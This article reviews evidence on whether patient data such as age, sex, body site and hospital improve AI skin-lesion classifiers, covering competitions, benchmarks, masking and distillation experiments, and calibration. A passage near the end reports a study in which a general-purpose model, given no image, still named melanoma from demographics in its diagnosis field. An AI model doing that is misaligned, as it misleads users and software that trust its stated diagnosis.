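Competitions test the value of patient data more strictly than most research comparisons because the organizers keep the diagnoses of the test images secret. The winners of the 2019 and 2020 competitions on dermoscopic images gained almost nothing from age, sex and body site on the test images. In 2024, patient data improved results on total-body photographs, but those data included the hospital's name. Few studies have tested models that combine images with patient data at hospitals that supplied no training data, and the ones described here lacked either a matched image-only model or the patient data.

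### What a hidden test set controls for

In a competition, teams submit predictions or code, and the organizers calculate the scores. Teams therefore cannot simply pick the version of their model that does best on the test images, as some researchers do with their own data.

Teams can still learn something about the test set by submitting repeatedly. The 2024 organizers therefore divided the test patients into two groups. Teams saw their scores on the "public" group immediately. They saw their scores on the larger "private" group, which decided the prizes, only after the deadline. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*, the organizers' analysis of the results, reports that 95.5% of official entries scored higher on the public group. The organizers take this as a sign of overfitting, although a slightly harder private group would have the same effect.

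A hidden test set shows much less about new hospitals, because a shortcut learned from the training clinics also works on test images from the same clinics. In 2024, seven of the nine centres in the test set had also supplied training data, and those seven account for 728 of the 935 patients in the private group. ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, a newer blind test, takes all its lesions from the same sources as its training set, so a good score shows that a model works on new lesions from the clinics that supplied its training data.

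### ISIC 2019: a gain that disappeared

The 2019 ISIC challenge had one task with dermoscopic images only and another that added age, sex and body site. *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that won both. The team trained its networks on images, froze their weights, then trained a small metadata network and a new classifier on top. Its final entries were ensembles, which average the predictions of many networks. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the networks and for the ensembles.

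| Model and test | Images only | With metadata |
|---|---:|---:|
| SENet154, cross-validation | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, cross-validation | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| EfficientNet-B6, cross-validation | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| Best ensemble, cross-validation | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| Final ensemble, official test | 63.6% | 63.4% |

The larger networks, which also took larger images as input, gained less from the patient data. Gessert and colleagues suggest that patient data mainly help models that do not use all the information in the image.

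The official test also contained lesions of an "unknown" class, outside the eight training diagnoses. For this class, the team added 353 training images of its own, showing healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. None of these images had patient data, so the network could learn that a blank record meant "unknown". The team tried to prevent this by blanking each field at random in 10% of training cases. Even so, the AUC for the unknown class fell from 0.775 to 0.612 when the team added patient data, and the team thinks this may be why the overall score did not improve.

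That explanation is probably incomplete. If metadata had raised sensitivity for the eight known diagnoses by 1.7 points, as in cross-validation, sensitivity for the unknown class would have had to fall by about 15 points to leave the nine-class average 0.2 points lower. In the paper's figures for each class, which define sensitivity differently from the official score, it fell only from 0.3% without metadata to 0% with them. The average AUC over the eight known diagnoses did not improve either; it was 0.941 without metadata and 0.940 with them. However, the unknown lesions count as negatives in those AUCs, so confusion about them could have hidden a small benefit.

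The two entries also averaged slightly different sets of network versions. The 0.2-point difference is too small to show that metadata did harm, but the 1.7-point gain did not appear in the official test.

### SIIM-ISIC 2020: four models out of 18

More than 3,300 teams entered the 2020 competition to predict the probability of melanoma in dermoscopic images. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes the winning ensemble of 18 networks, which reached an AUC of 0.949 on the private test images. Only four of the networks used metadata.

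Those metadata included age, sex and body site, but also two possible shortcuts, the size of the image file in bytes and the number of images of the patient. The dataset's creators had matched patients on the number of images, so that field should have carried little information about the diagnosis, but they had not done the same for file size.

Ha and colleagues observed that the image-only networks did better overall. On the private images, the average AUC was 0.930 for the 14 image-only networks and 0.924 for the four with metadata. This comparison is biased against the networks with metadata, because two of the four used smaller images than any image-only network. The closest comparison with and without metadata is between two EfficientNet-B4 networks that had the same image size and training settings.

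| EfficientNet-B4 | Cross-validation on 2020 images | Private test | Public test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images only | 0.9400 | 0.9299 | 0.9342 |
| With metadata | 0.9408 | 0.9302 | 0.9221 |

The difference on the private images is 0.0003. On the public images it is 40 times as large and in the opposite direction, which mainly reflects the noise in that smaller test. The public set had about a tenth as many images as the training set, so it probably contained only about 60 melanomas. Across the team's single models, public scores had essentially no correlation with cross-validation scores.

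Ha and colleagues kept the four metadata networks because these added diversity to the ensemble, and averaging works best when models make different mistakes. They did not report how the ensemble scored without the four networks, so the networks' contribution to the win is unknown.

The 2020 dataset also grouped images by patient so that models could compare each lesion with the patient's others. A later study tested this comparison with human readers. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* reports that earlier attempts to use such dermoscopic data showed no clear benefit. Dermoscopic collections mostly contain lesions that had worried a doctor, so they include few of the ordinary moles that would make an odd one stand out.

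### ISIC 2024: total-body photographs

The 2024 competition used crops from total-body photographs, each covering 15 by 15 mm of skin, rather than dermoscopic images. The task was triage, which meant selecting the few lesions that an expert should examine among the hundreds on a patient's skin.

The competition had 2,739 teams. The private test group had 370,704 lesions from 935 patients. About one lesion in 1,084 was cancer, for a total of 342 cancers: 190 basal cell carcinomas, 99 melanomas and 53 squamous cell carcinomas. The official score counted only the part of the AUC above 80% sensitivity, because a screening tool that misses more than 20% of cancers would be of little use. The winner scored 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 0.2.

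The winner's ordinary AUC was 0.967. The model flagged 51 lesions for every cancer it found at the cutoff that caught 80% of cancers, and 98 at the cutoff that caught 90%. Both figures are far below the overall 1,084 lesions per cancer, but they still mean many false alarms.

After the competition, the organizers ran an ablation on the winning model, which feeds the scores of three image networks into boosted trees. They left the image networks unchanged and retrained the trees on ten combinations of four kinds of input:

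- the scores computed from the image crops;
- "basic metadata", meaning age, sex, body site and hospital;
- measurements of size, colour and border that the camera's software makes from the photograph;
- patient context, meaning any value that relates the lesion to the patient's other lesions.

The table gives the AUC for any skin cancer, and the number of lesions flagged per cancer found at 80% sensitivity.

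| Inputs | AUC, no context | AUC, with context | Flagged per cancer, no context | Flagged per cancer, with context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crops | 0.922 | 0.923 | 143 | 161 |
| Crops and basic metadata | 0.937 | 0.948 | 121 | 98 |
| Measurements | 0.939 | 0.949 | 111 | 85 |
| Measurements and basic metadata | 0.941 | 0.957 | 111 | 64 |
| Crops, measurements and basic metadata | 0.956 | 0.967 | 73 | 51 |

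Adding basic metadata to the crops raises the AUC by 0.015. Adding the measurements raises it by another 0.019, and adding patient context by another 0.011. The gain from the measurements comes from image information that the networks had not extracted. The measurements alone also outperform the crops alone (p = 0.016).

The value of basic metadata depended on the model's other inputs. Adding basic metadata improved performance by 0.025 for crops with patient context, but by only 0.002 for measurements without patient context. None of the ten variants combined crops and measurements without basic metadata, so the study cannot show how much basic metadata add once a model has all the available image information.

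### Comparing a lesion with the patient's others

Patient context is a numerical version of the ugly duckling sign. One way to calculate it is to subtract the patient's average from the lesion's value and divide by the spread among the patient's lesions:

relative size = (lesion diameter − patient's average diameter) / patient's standard deviation

Suppose two patients each have a 6 mm lesion. The first patient's lesions average 3 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, so the relative size is 3, which is very unusual. The second patient's average 5 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, so the relative size is 0.5. A model that processes one lesion at a time receives the same diameter in both cases.

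Hasan and Rifat (2025) use this approach extensively in *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection*. Of the 214 inputs to their model for the same total-body images, 76 describe a property such as hue or size relative to the patient's other lesions. Another three summarize the patient's lesions as a whole, for example by counting them.

In the winning model, context raised the AUC from 0.956 to 0.967 (p < 0.001) and cut the number of lesions flagged per cancer from 73 to 51. In the 91 patients with a melanoma, the model gave 28% of melanomas the highest score of all the patient's lesions, and the median melanoma had five lesions above it. But a doctor who examined only the highest-scoring 5% of each patient's lesions would have missed 21% of the melanomas.

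These features need photographs of nearly all of a patient's skin, so the winning model cannot assess a lesion in isolation. Its result does not show that a few dermoscopic images of selected lesions would provide the same benefit.

Patient context may also contain some information about the hospital. Some centres photographed patients under cross-polarized light, which makes pigmented lesions easier for the software to detect, and others used white light. The number of lesions the software finds on a patient therefore depends partly on which light the hospital used.

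### The hospital's name among the metadata

A model can use the hospital as a shortcut because clinics differ in whom they photograph and treat. In 2024 the "basic metadata" included the hospital's name, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.015 gain over crops alone came from the hospital and how much from the patient's age, sex and body site.

An overall AUC can reward a model for knowing the hospital even when this does not help any doctor. Suppose that two hospitals contribute equal numbers of harmless lesions, but hospital A contributes three quarters of the cancers. A program that knows only the hospital's name gives every lesion from A the same high score and every lesion from B the same low one. In a random pair of one cancer and one harmless lesion, there is a 37.5% chance that the cancer comes from A and the harmless lesion from B, which is the correct order. In 50% of pairs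 both come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The AUC is:

0.375 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.625

This AUC is well above chance, yet the program cannot help a doctor at either hospital choose which lesion to examine. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would remove this effect. Another option is to retrain the trees with age, sex and site, without the hospital. The published ablation includes neither analysis.

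Of the 935 patients in the test set, 207 came from two Australian centres that had contributed no training images, so the centres' names were absent from the model's training data. This group was suited to external validation, but the published results pool these patients with the rest. The organizers advise testing such models on local patients, and recalibrating them if necessary, before using them anywhere new.

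### MILK10k: two photographs of each lesion

The MILK10k benchmark has 479 hidden test lesions, each with a dermoscopic image and a close-up, and 11 possible diagnoses. The metadata include age, sex, body site, skin tone and software-generated scores for visible features such as ulceration, blood vessels and pen ink.

Nguyen and colleagues tested JI-ADF, their attention-based design, on this official set with every combination of inputs. The table gives averages over the 11 diagnoses. Macro F1 is the benchmark's main measure.

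| Inputs | AUC | Sensitivity | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Metadata only | 0.796 | 36.7% | 0.325 |
| Close-up | 0.799 | 39.1% | 0.392 |
| Close-up and metadata | 0.834 | 38.9% | 0.376 |
| Dermoscopic image | 0.807 | 41.6% | 0.420 |
| Dermoscopic image and metadata | 0.829 | 45.1% | 0.413 |
| Both images | 0.866 | 46.4% | 0.456 |
| Both images and metadata | 0.866 | 53.6% | 0.505 |

With one image, metadata raised the AUC but slightly lowered macro F1. With both images, it left the AUC unchanged and raised macro F1 by 0.049. The benchmark counts a diagnosis as positive only if its probability is at least 50%, so the metadata may have raised more correct diagnoses to that cutoff or above without ranking the lesions any better.

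A few rare lesions could also account for much of the gain in sensitivity. The published rates imply that the test set has only five vascular lesions, of which the full model identified three. Identifying one more would raise the average sensitivity across the 11 classes by 1/5 × 1/11, or 1.8 points, so four lesions from classes this small could account for the whole gain of 7.2 points. Small changes to the model also affected its AUC, which was 0.866 with the full design but 0.880 and 0.882 with two simpler versions of the fusion step.

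Metadata alone gave almost as high an AUC as a dermoscopic image, which is surprising for four facts about a patient. Nguyen and colleagues do not list the metadata fields they used. If these included the scores for blood vessels, pigmentation and ink, their metadata-only model received information from the images.

In *DVM-SLC*, Çetinel, Gül and Öztaş Kara (2026) used only age, sex, lesion site and skin tone as metadata. They cross-validated their models on the 5,240 MILK10k training lesions and did not use the blind test. For a network that received both images of each lesion, adding metadata raised the AUC from 0.837 to 0.869 and macro F1 from 0.408 to 0.417, while accuracy stayed at 69%.

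Metadata raised the two-image model's AUC only to 0.869, the same as that of the dermoscopic-only model (95% interval for the difference: −0.019 to +0.018). Adding the close-up had evidently weakened the network, and the metadata only made up for that loss. Macro F1 was 0.040 higher with the close-up and metadata than with the dermoscopic image alone (interval: 0.015 to 0.064), so rare diagnoses may have benefited.

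Adding single fields gave erratic results. Adding sex alone lowered macro F1 from 0.408 to 0.333, and adding skin tone alone lowered it to 0.346. A single uninformative field should not lower the score that much, so these figures probably reflect differences between training runs. Çetinel and colleagues call the comparisons between fields descriptive and did not test each one for significance.

### Dermoscopic models on new data

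Image-only models can lose much of their accuracy when tested on images from another hospital. In *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on HAM10000, whose images come from Austria and Australia. The networks' balanced accuracy was between 66% and 70% in cross-validation. On 15,172 images from Barcelona, it fell by 25 percentage points, and the ranking of the networks reversed. In most large dermoscopic studies, the gains from adding age, sex and lesion site are small compared with that loss.

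Three of the studies below tested dermoscopic models with metadata on data beyond their own splits. The table adds the image-only networks for comparison.

| Study | Result on development data | Result on new data | Matched image-only model on the new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gessert and colleagues | 74.2% balanced accuracy | 63.4% on the official ISIC 2019 test | Yes, 63.6% |
| Alptekin and colleagues | 89.2% balanced accuracy | 56.8% on the official ISIC 2019 test, or 65.0% with an adjusted decision rule | No |
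| Alptekin and colleagues | 93.2% accuracy, eight diagnoses | 95.5% accuracy on PH², melanoma or not | The model ran without metadata |
| Saeed and colleagues | 95.4% accuracy, six diagnoses | 82.5% accuracy on Derm7pt | No |
| Pınar and colleagues | 66–70% balanced accuracy | 25 points lower in Barcelona | All models were image-only |

Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, added age and body site to three image networks. Balanced accuracy was 89.2% on their own test split of ISIC 2019 but 56.8% on the official test, even though they had excluded the unknown class. Adjusting the decision rule to favour balanced accuracy recovered about eight percentage points.

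Part of the 32-point drop probably comes from an inflated initial score. The team split its own data by image, so photographs of the same lesion could appear in both the training and test sets. For the official test, they retrained the model on all the development images. Without an image-only model tested on the same official images, it is unclear whether age and site made the drop smaller or larger.

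Alptekin and colleagues' model appeared to do much better on PH², a separate collection of 160 dermoscopic images of nevi and 40 of melanomas. It found 37 of the 40 melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 96.3% of the nevi. But separating melanomas from nevi is easier than choosing among eight diagnoses. PH² also lacks the metadata that the model needs, so they removed the part of the model that uses it and tested on images alone, which means the result externally validates only the image networks.

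Saeed, Afify and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal deep learning ensemble framework for skin cancer detection*, trained their model on ISIC images and tested it on 962 images from Derm7pt, the Seven-Point Checklist collection. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 82.5%. Nevi raised overall accuracy because they make up 60% of the Derm7pt images and the model's sensitivity for them was 96.5%. Sensitivity was 68.1% for melanoma and 30% for dermatofibroma, and balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the six diagnoses, was about 60%.

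The metadata in this study included whether the lesion was benign or malignant, which is label leakage. On Derm7pt, the model missed 80 of 251 melanomas and gave at least 47 of them a benign diagnosis. A network that relied on a correct malignancy field would rarely make that mistake, so the field was probably missing or unhelpful there. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing the leaked answer rather than from the change of hospital. Saeed and colleagues credit metadata with helping the model generalize, but they report no image-only result on Derm7pt to support this.

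### Calibration on new data

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They group predictions by confidence and weight each group's gap by the number of predictions in the group. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 diagnoses and 80 are correct, that group's gap is 0.10.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. For example, if the scores of two possible diagnoses differ by 2, the model gives the leading one a probability of 88%. With T = 2, the difference falls to 1 and the probability to 73%. The leading diagnosis stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Researchers choose T using images kept out of both training and testing.

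Models with metadata can be well calibrated on data similar to their training data. Nguyen and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.032 on the MILK10k benchmark. Çetinel and colleagues found an error of 0.037 in cross-validation. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.035, improving calibration in two of the three folds and slightly worsening it in the other. Alptekin and colleagues reduced the error on their own split from 0.053 to 0.021 with two-stage temperature scaling, although ordinary temperature scaling reduced it further, to 0.015.

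These figures do not guarantee reliable probabilities on other data. Alptekin and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.027 on PH², but that was without metadata, and they give no calibration error for the official ISIC 2019 test. Accuracy on that test was 75.6%, compared with 93.2% on their own split. If the model's average confidence had stayed near 93%, its calibration error on the official test would have been at least 0.17.

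Recalibrating a model with local images does not always work. Pınar and colleagues set aside 961 images from Barcelona to choose a new T for each of their six image-only networks, and calibration improved in only two. One likely reason is that T raises or lowers a model's confidence in all diagnoses at once. It cannot make melanoma more probable relative to other diagnoses at a clinic where melanoma is more common. It also cannot correct a model that uses metadata if age or body site predicts the diagnosis differently at the new hospital.

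## Experiments that remove or change the patient data

A model that gains accuracy from patient data may combine them sensibly with the image, or it may rely so heavily on age and symptoms that it makes little use of the image. Researchers can investigate this by removing or changing the patient data and measuring the effect. In the most thorough such experiment, which used smartphone photographs, a model lost almost half its balanced accuracy when the patient data were blank. Training on deliberately incomplete records prevented most of that loss. Dermoscopic models have had much less testing of this kind.

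### Four tests of dependence

| Test | Procedure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata-only model | Train a model on the patient data without the image | How well the fields predict the diagnosis in that dataset | Does not show how a combined model uses the fields |
| Withholding | Blank one or more fields | With retraining, the value of the fields; without it, the trained model's dependence on them | A trained model may never have met such a blank record |
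| Shuffling | Exchange a field's values at random among the test patients | The trained model's dependence on correct values | Can create impossible patients and leaves some values unchanged |
| Altered field | Change one field of a real case and keep the image | How far that field moves an individual diagnosis | Nobody knows the right answer for the altered case |

Accuracy from patient data alone depends on the model. For instance, *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images* reports 40.6% accuracy with one classifier and 49.4% with another when both used only age, sex and body site. The first classifier reached 90.3% from dermoscopic images alone and 95.0% from images and patient data together.

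Patient data alone outperformed images alone in *LiwTERM-r* (Souza Júnior, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which used the dermoscopic ISIC 2019 images. Balanced accuracy was 57% from age, sex and site, 52% from the image and 73% from both. The image network was weak because the team had frozen a general-purpose network instead of adapting it to skin lesions. Conventional networks in the same comparison reached 75% from the images alone. A combined model with such a weak image network depends on patient data because it extracts little from the image. The results therefore don't show that age, sex and site are more informative than a dermoscopic image.

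Souza Júnior and colleagues also retrained their model on smartphone images with one field of patient data at a time. Balanced accuracy was 63% without patient data, 70% with age, 69% with whether the lesion had changed, and 64% with itching. A set of five fields reached 76%, slightly more than the 74% from the whole record, but the team chose that set for its high score. Because they retrained the model each time, these figures measure what the fields can contribute, not how a finished model would perform if a clinic left a field blank.

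### What happens when the record is blank

Barua and colleagues trained two versions of a small network on PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone dataset, one with unaltered patient records and the other with randomly blanked fields (masking). They trained each version in two forms, one using only the correct labels and one also learning from a larger network (distillation). They then tested the trained models with different shares of the fields available. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

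| Share of fields kept | Unmasked, labels only | Unmasked, distilled | Masked, labels only | Masked, distilled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 69.5% | 74.3% | 70.9% | 76.3% |
| 40% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 68.8% | 73.0% |
| 0% | 48.7% | 43.5% | 67.5% | 70.6% |

When tested without patient data, the distilled network's score fell from 80.1% to 43.5% after training on unmasked records, and from 78.4% to 70.6% after training on masked ones. A larger image-only network scored 67.3%. The small network could evidently learn a good deal from the images, since a version trained on masked records with labels only scored 67.5% without patient data.

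The larger network's results give an estimate of how much of such a drop comes from lost information. The network scored 81.4% with full records, while an image-only model of the same type scored 67.3%, so the patient data added about 14 points. When the researchers blanked the records without retraining, the score fell to 45.2%, about 22 points below the image-only model. Those 22 points reflect the network's inability to work without patient data rather than the value of the lost information. The split is approximate because the 81.4% and 45.2% come from one training run and the 67.3% is an average of five.

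Unanswered fields in this dataset may explain part of the sharp drop in accuracy. Nearly all the incomplete records belong to non-cancerous lesions, and the network receives the same zeros whether a categorical field was deliberately blanked or never answered. It may therefore have treated a completely blank record as strong evidence against cancer. A model that missed every case of the three cancers could not exceed 50% balanced accuracy over the six diagnoses. The 43.5% result is consistent with this explanation, but Barua and colleagues do not report which diagnoses the network missed.

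Heat maps showed which image areas influenced the distilled networks. In three published examples, the unmasked network's attention moved from the lesion towards hair and a surgical marker spot as fields were removed from the patient record. For about 28% of the test lesions, the masked network was always correct but the unmasked network was wrong when the record was blank.

### How masking and distillation work

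Each time an image comes up in training, the program draws a random number r between 0 and 1, then another for each of the 21 fields. It keeps the fields whose numbers are below r and blanks the rest. For example, if r is 0.6 and the draws are 0.31 for age, 0.85 for sex, 0.12 for body site and 0.77 for bleeding, the program keeps age and body site and blanks sex and bleeding.

The program blanks all the columns of a field together. Blanking single columns could produce an encoding that no real record would have. Varying r also matters, because it makes every number of kept fields from 0 to 21 equally likely:

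P(k fields kept) = ∫₀¹ C(21, k) rᵏ (1 − r)²¹⁻ᵏ dr = 1/22

C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 21 fields. About one training record in 22 is thus completely blank. If r were always 0.5, only about one record in two million would be.

In distillation, a small "student" network learns partly from the answers of a larger "teacher". Here the teacher always received the full record, while the masked student received only what remained after blanking. The student minimized this loss:

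loss = 0.5 × label loss + 0.5 × T² × KL(teacher, student)

The label loss penalizes wrong diagnoses. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, with both computed from scores divided by a temperature T of 2. Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information than a label does. For example, the teacher may assign a lesion a 60% probability of being basal cell carcinoma and a 30% probability of being squamous cell carcinoma.

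Masking produced the robustness, and distillation mainly raised accuracy. Averaged over all levels of data availability, distillation added 4.7 points to the masked student's accuracy and 1.8 to the unmasked student's. Distillation also reduced the accuracy lost to masking when records were complete, from 3.8 points to 1.7.

Without masking, distillation may have increased the student's dependence on patient data. On blank records, the distilled student scored 5 points lower than the one trained only on labels, a difference of about two standard errors. The teacher's outputs depended heavily on the patient data, so training the student to match them may have passed on that dependence.

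These results come from one split of one dataset, with only eight melanomas in the test set. The experiment also removed fields independently, whereas hurried clinicians may skip a whole section of the form, such as the patient's history.

### MetaBlock-SE and naturally missing fields

Pereira, Rocha and colleagues explain in *The more the merrier* that MetaBlock-SE writes the patient's record as a sentence and converts it into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A missing field can then be left out of the sentence.

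According to Barua and colleagues, MetaBlock-SE's developers tested it on PAD-UFES-20 with 0% to 70% of the patient data missing. It performed well at lower levels of missing data but fell below image-only models once more than half the data were missing. The developers had trained a separate model for each level, so each could adapt to the gaps. By contrast, the masked student is a single model that covers every level, and it still beat Barua and colleagues' image-only network on blank records. The masked student looks more practical for a clinic where completeness varies from patient to patient, but the two methods have not been compared directly on the same missing fields.

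Leaving fields out of the text can also discard real answers. Pereira and colleagues had language models write a short medical history from each record, with instructions to omit anything marked "N/A" or "False". The text is therefore the same whether a patient reported no pain or was never asked. This hides missing values that a model might use as a shortcut, but it also hides informative negatives, such as the consistent "no" to pain from patients with actinic keratosis.

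Souza Júnior and colleagues tested their model on a larger Brazilian collection of 15,112 smartphone images, in which about 14% of records lack the body region. Balanced accuracy with patient data was 71%, compared with 74% on PAD-UFES-20. Image-only accuracy also fell, from 63% to 60%, so patient data added 11 points in both collections. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the missing fields reduced accuracy.

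### Shuffling a field across patients

*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) includes an early shuffling test. The model used ordinary clinical photographs from a US remote-consultation service and 45 facts about each patient to distinguish 26 common conditions, mostly rashes and other non-cancerous problems. Its first diagnosis was correct in 71% of 3,756 test cases.

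Liu and colleagues randomly shuffled the values of one field at a time among the test patients. Shuffling the patient's own description of the problem, such as "acne", "hair loss" or "rash", had the largest effect, reducing accuracy by an average of 1.2%. A history of psoriasis and the duration of the problem were also among the most influential fields. They concluded that the model was relatively robust to errors in the patient data.

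The average drop in performance can understate the effect on patients whose data are wrong. If 5% of patients have a history of psoriasis, shuffling changes the recorded history for only 9.5% of all patients (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). An average drop of 0.5 points would then mean a drop of about 5 points among the patients whose record changed. Shuffling can also understate how much the model depends on a field when fields overlap, because the model can recover some of the shuffled information from the other fields.

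Liu and colleagues then set all 45 fields to "unknown". This could exaggerate the value of the data, because the model had been trained with patient data, so they also trained a new model on images only. It did slightly better than the original model with its fields set to "unknown". Patient data added 4 to 5 points, however many photographs a case had.

The two image-only results were close, whereas Barua and colleagues' larger network had a 22-point gap. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues randomly set fields to "unknown" during training, a form of masking. They also had far more training cases and up to six photographs of each. However, the dermatologists who supplied the correct diagnoses had read the same patient data, so some of the 4 to 5 points may reflect better agreement with them rather than better diagnosis.

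### General-purpose models with patient data in the prompt

General-purpose AI models can also combine photographs with patient data, which users add to the prompt as text. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested three low- to mid-priced models on 78 cases photographed by the patients. The patient data included age group, sex, skin type, body site, symptoms and duration.

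The study had no biopsy standard, so the researchers compared each model with two dermatologists and used a third as a human baseline, rotating the three dermatologists through these roles. "Any match" in the table means at least one of the model's diagnoses was on either dermatologist's list. "Top match" means the model's first diagnosis was also the pair's combined first choice.

| | Any match, photos only | Any match, with data | Top match, photos only | Top match, with data |
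|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.8% | 64.1% | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 68.4% | 64.5% | 29.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 53.0% | 17.1% | 22.2% |
| Third dermatologist | 74.4% | – | 28.6% | – |

Patient data improved Claude's results on all four of the study's measures and GPT-4o-mini's on three, but worsened Gemini's on all four. The four measures score largely the same answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

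The sample is also very small. Gemini's loss of 4 points in top matches is about three cases. If the extra text changed the outcome in 15% of cases, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points either way. Dolphin and Knowles give no confidence intervals, and their selection method favoured cases the dermatologists were less certain about.

Claude's improvement may partly come from how it worded its answers. The researchers matched each answer to a fixed list of conditions and counted unmatched names as wrong. With photographs only, they could match 89.4% of Claude's answers and all of the other two models' answers. If patient data led Claude to use more standard names, its score would rise even if its diagnoses were no better.

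### Changing one field while keeping the image

The most direct test of a dermoscopic classifier would be to alter only the age, sex or body site in real cases and count how many diagnoses change. No such count appears to have been published. *Evaluation of the importance of metadata in skin lesion classification* notes a lack of in-depth analysis even of which patient-data fields matter most.

The closest experiment changed the patient's description but used no image. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three general-purpose models that an image was attached and asked them to diagnose "my skin mole". Each prompt gave the user's age, sex and race, and Vohra repeated it 100 times.

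Claude Opus 4.7 named melanoma in 94 of 100 answers to a 65-year-old white man and in 5 of 100 to a 65-year-old white woman. It never named it for a Black man or woman of that age. GPT-5.4 most often named a harmless mole for every group of 32-year-olds, melanoma for older white people, and seborrheic keratosis for older people described as Black or brown. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined to give a diagnosis.

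Vohra points out that melanoma is more common in older white men, so the experiment cannot separate bias from knowledge of risk. The direction of the shift in Claude's answers is reasonable, but its size is not, because most moles are harmless even at 65 and the risk differs between men and women by far less than 94 to 5. When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude declined all 100 times and the effect vanished, although a sound estimate of risk would not depend on that wording.

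In 62 of the 94 melanoma answers, Claude's explanation included a warning that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained melanoma. Software that reads only that field would pass on the diagnosis without the warning.

### Telling overreliance from sound use of risk

Age and body site affect the probability of melanoma, so a model that uses them correctly will change some diagnoses when these values change and lose accuracy when researchers shuffle or remove them. Dependence on patient data therefore does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut. The number of changed diagnoses is by itself a poor measure of overreliance, because even a small, justified shift in predicted probability can change the diagnosis of a lesion near the cutoff.

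The size of the shift is more informative. In the dermoscopic SIIM-ISIC 2020 data, the odds of melanoma are about 2.7 times as high for head and neck lesions as for torso lesions. Suppose a model gives a torso lesion a 10% probability of melanoma. If the lesion's appearance is equally strong evidence of melanoma at both sites, relabelling it as head or neck should raise the probability to about 23%. A rise to 69% would mean the model had multiplied the odds by 20, far more than the data justify. The comparison should use the clinic's own melanoma rates, and it fails if the image contradicts the new label, as when a lesion relabelled as facial is surrounded by the skin ridges of a palm.

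A missing field offers another check. A model that handles uncertainty well would average over the values the field might have:

P(D | I) = Σ P(D | I, m) × P(m | I)

Here D is the disease, I the image and m a possible value of the missing field. If a lesion has a 25% probability of melanoma in a 70-year-old and 13% in a 30-year-old, and both ages are equally likely, the model should predict 19% when age is missing. A model that does this would perform about as well on blank records as a good image-only model. A score far below that level shows that the model relies too much on the patient data, although the fields may still be true risk factors.

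A model may perform well without the hospital's name and still use it as a shortcut whenever it is present, so this check does not replace tests at other hospitals.

### Remedies

Masked training has the best evidence, mainly from Barua and colleagues' smartphone experiment. It reduced performance only slightly when they combined it with distillation. Randomly blanking fields also weakens the link between blank fields and harmless lesions, because cancers then have blank fields too. But the network still uses whatever fields it receives, so masking offers little protection against wrong values or fields that leak the diagnosis.

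The amount of masking also matters. The winners of the 2019 dermoscopic competition blanked each field in 10% of training cases, which was probably too little to stop their model from treating a blank record as a sign of the "unknown" class. If they blanked age, sex and site independently, only one complete record in 1,000 would have lost all three.

GAMF-Net adds an extra loss on the image branch to help the image network learn from cases where patient data already point to the right diagnosis. In these cases, the combined prediction has little error left, so the image network learns little from the usual loss. Suppose the combined model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90%, while the image alone gives it 40%. The usual loss pushes the image score for that diagnosis up with a strength of 0.10, the remaining error. The extra loss, which has a weight of 0.3, adds 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18,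 nearly tripling the push. The mechanism is sound, but Zhuo and colleagues did not test their model without the extra loss, so its benefit is unmeasured.

A residual design, which adds the patient data as a correction to the image result, is not enough by itself to protect a network against blank records. Barua and colleagues' larger network was residual but still fell to 45.2% on blank records. All their masked networks were residual too, so the experiment does not show whether masking would work equally well with plain concatenation. GAMF-Net's exact fallback to the image prediction should prevent such a drop, but it has not been tested on blank records. Zhuo and colleagues also found that fixed, equal weights for the groups of fields gave a balanced accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 68.0% for learned weights, but this difference is within the variation between test folds.

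A clinic can also keep a separate image-only model for patients with blank records. Running both models on every patient would show when the patient data changed the diagnosis, so a doctor could check that data before acting on the result.

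## Accuracy by age, sex and skin tone

A classifier with good average accuracy can still miss more cancers in one group of patients than in another. Models that receive only images show such gaps. Adding patient data could widen or narrow these gaps, but no study described here trained the same model with and without patient data and compared its accuracy by age, sex or skin tone.

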